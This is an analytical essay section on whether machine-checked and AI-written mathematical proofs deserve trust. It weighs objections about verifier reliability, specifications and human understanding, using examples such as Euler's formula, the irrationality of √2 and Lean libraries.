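An unchecked machine-written proof may deserve less trust than a human one with the same gaps. In the thread on AI-written proofs, Emily Riehl recalls an essay by the mathematician William Thurston about how much is lost when mathematicians put their ideas into speech and then into writing. Riehl thinks this explains why human proofs are more reliable than they look. The author can often supply a missing step, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. A reader has less reason to expect either when a language model wrote the proof.

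The regress objection is weaker against checked proofs. DeMillo and Lipton's list of what a mathematician has to trust begins with the hidden reasoning of the model that found the argument. That doesn't belong on the list, because the kernel checks a proof the same way wherever it came from. The compiler and the kernel do belong there, as the false Collatz proof of July 2026 showed. DeMillo and Lipton attribute the failure of the independent checker nanoda to "shared architectural blind spots", but the two programs had different bugs.

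They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one undetected flaw in a shared library lets people prove anything. This could happen, but once somebody finds the flaw, maintainers can correct the checker and rerun it on the whole library, and every proof that depended on the flaw will fail. Mathematicians have no comparable way to recheck the printed literature when a widely cited lemma turns out to be false.

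In 1979 Harvey Abramson asked supporters of verification what would verify the verifier. De Millo and colleagues thought the point was technically correct but did not think it made verification meaningless. That answer still works today, because the premise requires only that the risk of error be negligible. After several independent checks, the risk is probably much smaller than in an ordinary long proof.

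Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, believes results verified in Lean but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He thinks mathematicians should practise the scepticism of Descartes and accept only what has convinced them personally. For example, a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a third point fails, and the failure convinces them. With a certificate, they learn that the claim is true without having that experience.

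The authority behind a Lean proof is unusually open because, as *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) points out, all the trust rests on a checker that its users share and have examined for years. Mathematicians also rely on authority without Lean. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups took more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, and almost everyone who cites it has taken their word. A Lean proof makes such dependence safer. Friedman's complaint is that a certificate doesn't provide the experience of seeing why a claim is true. No improvement in the checker would supply that experience, so the complaint is about what people want from proofs.

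### Whether the statement is the right one

The objection from specification is also old. De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that people begin with an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step from that idea to a formal specification must be informal too. Maurer agreed, arguing that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but only people can say whether the specification describes what they wanted. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, later presented this division as an advantage in *In reply to comments*, calling the specification a "logical firewall" between the question of what we would like to have and the question of whether we have it.

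DeMillo and Lipton argue that a machine can produce a flawless mathematical proof about the wrong objects. Their example is Euler's formula. Euler claimed that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Mathematicians took another century to work out which solids the formula covers.

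It can, but a kernel tends to expose mistakes like Euler's. If a formal definition of "polyhedron" included picture frames, the formula would be false and nobody could prove it. The dangerous errors make a theorem weaker than intended, as discussed in the earlier section on statements and definitions. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for truly interesting theorems, the work on definitions will never end and provers will always report failure. This repeats the 1979 prediction, which the Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification have already refuted.

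Kallel and El Louadi raise a subtler difficulty. Somebody who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so checks in passing that the statement makes sense. For example, a reader of the proof about primes equal to 4, from the same earlier section, would notice that it ends once it derives a contradiction from the assumptions, before odd numbers come up. This check is lost when the kernel verifies the lines instead. So if people accept the conclusion of the replacement argument and stop reading proofs, they lose some of their evidence for its second premise. Test lemmas, uniqueness theorems and dependency graphs can make up for part of the loss, but somebody has to decide to use them, whereas people reading proofs checked the statements without setting out to.

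### Whether truth is all that anyone wants

In their discussion of utility, DeMillo and Lipton suppose that the specification is perfect and the checker has no faults, and still ask what use an unreadable proof is. They think a proof is valuable for the techniques that other people can take from it and apply to new problems. They consider a manuscript's usefulness "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it.

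Sphere packing is good evidence for the first part of this. When Viazovska solved the problem in eight dimensions, several mathematicians understood the proof within days. Henry Cohn recalled, in a passage that Lipton quotes, that within a week he and three others had worked with Viazovska to adapt the method to 24 dimensions. The counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model found in May 2026, had a similar reception. On the day of the announcement, Noga Alon and other mathematicians published a shorter version that people could follow, and one of them, Will Sawin, later worked out an explicit constant for the result.

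In a 1994 essay quoted by Collas (2026), Thurston wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding." If that is the product, a theorem that nobody understands is at best half-finished. Terence Tao takes a similar view in the thread on AI-written proofs. People searching for a proof learn from failed attempts and comparisons with earlier work, and some of what they learn shapes how they write the proof up. A machine-made proof can lack those insights even if it passes every test.

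But "effectively zero" is an exaggeration. An engineer who relies on a verified compiler wants it to be correct and doesn't care why it is. A mathematician can use Fermat's Last Theorem as a step in another proof without having read Wiles. Asperti and colleagues add that in any given logical system, some short statements have no short proof. Rather than give up such theorems for the sake of elegance, they would look for tools to manage the complexity. Even DeMillo and Lipton don't want to ban Lean proofs, which they liken to long, boring calculations.

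They also claim, wrongly, that a machine-checked proof conveys only a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". Anyone can learn more by changing the proof and running the checker again. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (Avigad, 2023) describes dropping a hypothesis to see what breaks. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives an example from the project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The original theorem contained the bound 2*K*¹², where a smaller exponent is better. A mathematician named Liao found that changing one constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8 improves the exponent to 11, and the existing formal proof seems to have made it quite easy to formalise the improvement.

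Some people find that formalising is itself a way of understanding. Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that "mathematics is about understanding" is too vague to be much help, because nobody can say when understanding has happened or how to verify it. Formalising by hand offers one answer, because published proofs are often at the wrong level of generality or repeat an argument without identifying the common pattern. The person formalising them has to fix these problems, and the resulting code records the fixes in a form others can check.

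Avigad reports that the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to formalise a difficult theorem whose proof he was not sure of. Halfway through, Scholze said he had learned "what actually makes the proof work", which was a reduction from a problem about real numbers to an easier kind of problem about integers. Scholze had not written the Lean code, but the people who did had to ask what each step was for.

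When an AI system does the formalising, nobody has to ask the questions that formalising by hand raises. The resulting code may look much the same as handwritten code, so it no longer shows that a person has understood anything. Nuccio's argument gives people a good reason to keep formalising by hand, but it doesn't show that readers could recover understanding from machine-written code.

In *Formalize everything, now!*, Lean Pool co-founder Justin Asher (2026) instead takes the speed of AI systems as a reason to formalize all known mathematics. Asher expects machines to produce more mathematics than people can read, and thinks they can build safely only on what is already formal. The unit distance result shows how much work missing prerequisites can add. Its new argument is short but uses class field theory, an advanced part of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A Lean version that assumed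 two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, and one that assumed nothing took 1.2 million. Asher wants this work done once for everybody, in a single public library. Jared Duker Lichtman, who proposed such a project, estimates it would take 10 billion lines, about 4,000 times the length of Mathlib.

This is a strong case for checking everything, but the library still needs people who understand it. Asher admits that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be difficult to build on, because it proves its prerequisites only in the special cases it needs. In the library Asher describes, everybody reuses one definition of each concept and one proof of each result, and somebody has to decide what those definitions are.

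Some authors no longer read everything in their own papers. AI agents produced the constructions, proofs, draft text and Lean code for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026). Its author chose the questions, read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendices, checked the main Lean definitions and statements, and relied on the checker for the lower-level details. This is a sensible compromise, and disclosing it lets readers know which parts a human has read.

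### A library that nobody can follow

A thought experiment can isolate the third premise. In an imaginary library, every lemma is true and experts have audited every target statement (the main theorems the library exists to provide), but no person can follow any of the proofs. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, recalls a similar idea from the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who in 1999 imagined a desktop oracle called Pythiagora that instantly determines whether any proposed theorem is true. The imaginary library is more limited because it covers only the theorems it contains.

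The library's users could still apply the audited theorems in physics or engineering, search for a result by its name or formal statement, and combine results. For example, if the library contains `sqrt2_irrational` and a theorem that adding a fraction to an irrational number gives an irrational number, a user can prove that 1 + √2 is irrational, and the kernel will confirm it. This would feel much like using Mathlib, except that users would need more care with the intermediate lemmas, which are true but may rest on definitions that nobody has audited.

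Generalising a proof would be harder without understanding it. Someone who understands the proof that √2 is irrational can see that it depends on one fact, that a whole number *a* is even whenever *a*² is even. They can ask which other numbers behave like 2. If 3 divides *a*², it also divides *a*, so √3 is also irrational. But 4 divides 2² and not 2, so the argument fails for 4, as it should, because √4 is 2, which is rational.

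A user of the imaginary library can only replace 2 with another number and run the checker. If the proof relies on every number being either even or odd, the checker will reject the versions for both 3 and 4, although the theorem holds for one of them. The user learns that this proof doesn't carry over, but not whether the theorem does.

With an AI prover, the user could get an answer for each number and might guess the pattern, that whole numbers other than perfect squares have irrational square roots. The prover could then try to prove the guess. So people can sometimes generalise by experiment if the statement contains something to vary, such as the exponent 12. Viazovska's colleagues had no such shortcut. They needed the method itself, and adapting it takes more than replacing an 8 with a 24.

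Repair would depend entirely on machines. If an AI system failed to fix a proof that a new version of Lean had broken, the users could not fix it themselves, and they would have to freeze the library or delete the theorem. Maurer's comparison with compilers fails here. Programmers don't read machine instructions because they have the source code, which they can change when something goes wrong. For a formal proof, the equivalent of source code would be an argument that people can follow, and the users of this library don't have one.

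They would also find it hard to notice a wrong concept. The audit ensures that each definition means what people intended, but people can intend the wrong thing. Suppose the library contains Euler's formula, vertices − edges + faces = 2, for convex polyhedra (solids without dents or holes). The theorem is true and faithfully stated. Someone who follows a good proof sees that convexity matters only because it makes the surface a deformed sphere. This suggests a better concept, in which the shape of the surface determines the number. The number is 2 for a sphere and 0 for a ring like the picture frame. The hollow cube has two sphere-like surfaces, one outside and one inside, so its number is 4. Someone who sees only the theorem about convex solids has no hint of this better concept.

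Myers describes how the same problem would appear within a library. An AI system might write and polish a thousand proofs on top of awkward definitions without ever reporting that the same inconvenience keeps coming up. A human contributor who hit the same obstacle for the tenth time would suggest changing the definition. Programs can detect some problems of this kind. Avigad quotes Riccardo Brasca on a change to Mathlib after which a linter flagged every theorem that no longer needed a certain assumption. But somebody first had to prove the more general result that made this possible.

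The third premise, then, is close to true for people who only apply theorems, but it is false for those who extend the mathematics or maintain the library. Maintainers could still read the statements, names and dependency graph, but they would lose the experience of using the definitions in proofs, which is how contributors usually discover that a definition is bad.

### Whether AI explanations would fill the gap

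The users could ask an AI system to explain the proofs. If its explanations were accurate and clear, people could follow the library, and most of the difficulties above would shrink. The explanations could also draw on plenty of material about how the proofs were found. Eric Vergo pointed out in the thread on AI-written proofs that an AI system working with Lean can record every failed attempt and change of strategy, whereas human mathematicians forget theirs or wipe them off the blackboard. Tao had found such records from the AI system AlphaEvolve "in some ways more interesting than the final results".

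No kernel checks an explanation written in English, and a fluent one can be convincing even if it describes an argument the formal proof doesn't use. Someone who wants to know why a theorem is true can still learn from it if the argument is sound, but a maintainer who has to repair the formal proof needs an explanation of that particular proof.

To make such explanations easier to test, Lehalle suggests that papers present a proof as a series of intermediate claims and state which hypotheses each claim uses and where else it might apply. Other mathematicians can then see which steps are weak and worth improving, and which are strong enough to reuse. Lehalle suggests this because Lean scripts, in Lehalle's assessment, convey no purpose and mix the main reasoning with routine support. Lehalle offers the formal version of this idea as work in progress and invites corrections.

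If an AI explanation had this form, people could test parts of it mechanically. They could formalise each intermediate claim and check in the dependency graph whether the proof uses it. They could also delete a hypothesis described as essential. If the kernel still accepts the proof, the explanation is wrong about that hypothesis.

Suppose a formal proof that √2 is irrational uses a lemma about primes, and an AI system explains that the proof works because 2 is prime. Replacing 2 with 3 or 5 should then leave the proof intact, and replacing it with 6 should break it. If so, the explanation matches the proof, but it still doesn't give the full reason the theorem holds, because √6 is also irrational even though 6 is not prime.

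Tests on people would be more informative. Researchers could give one group of readers the explanation and another group an equally fluent account of a different proof. They could then ask both groups to predict which changes to the theorem would make the formal proof fail. Only an explanation that matches the proof should help with this.

None of these tests shows whether an explanation conveys why anyone would think of the argument. Lipton's standard for that comes from how mathematicians use one another's work. They read a proof, understand it and then make a new one. A researcher could apply this standard by giving some readers a theorem with its AI-written explanation and others the theorem alone, then comparing how many in each group solve a related problem that the theorem doesn't settle.
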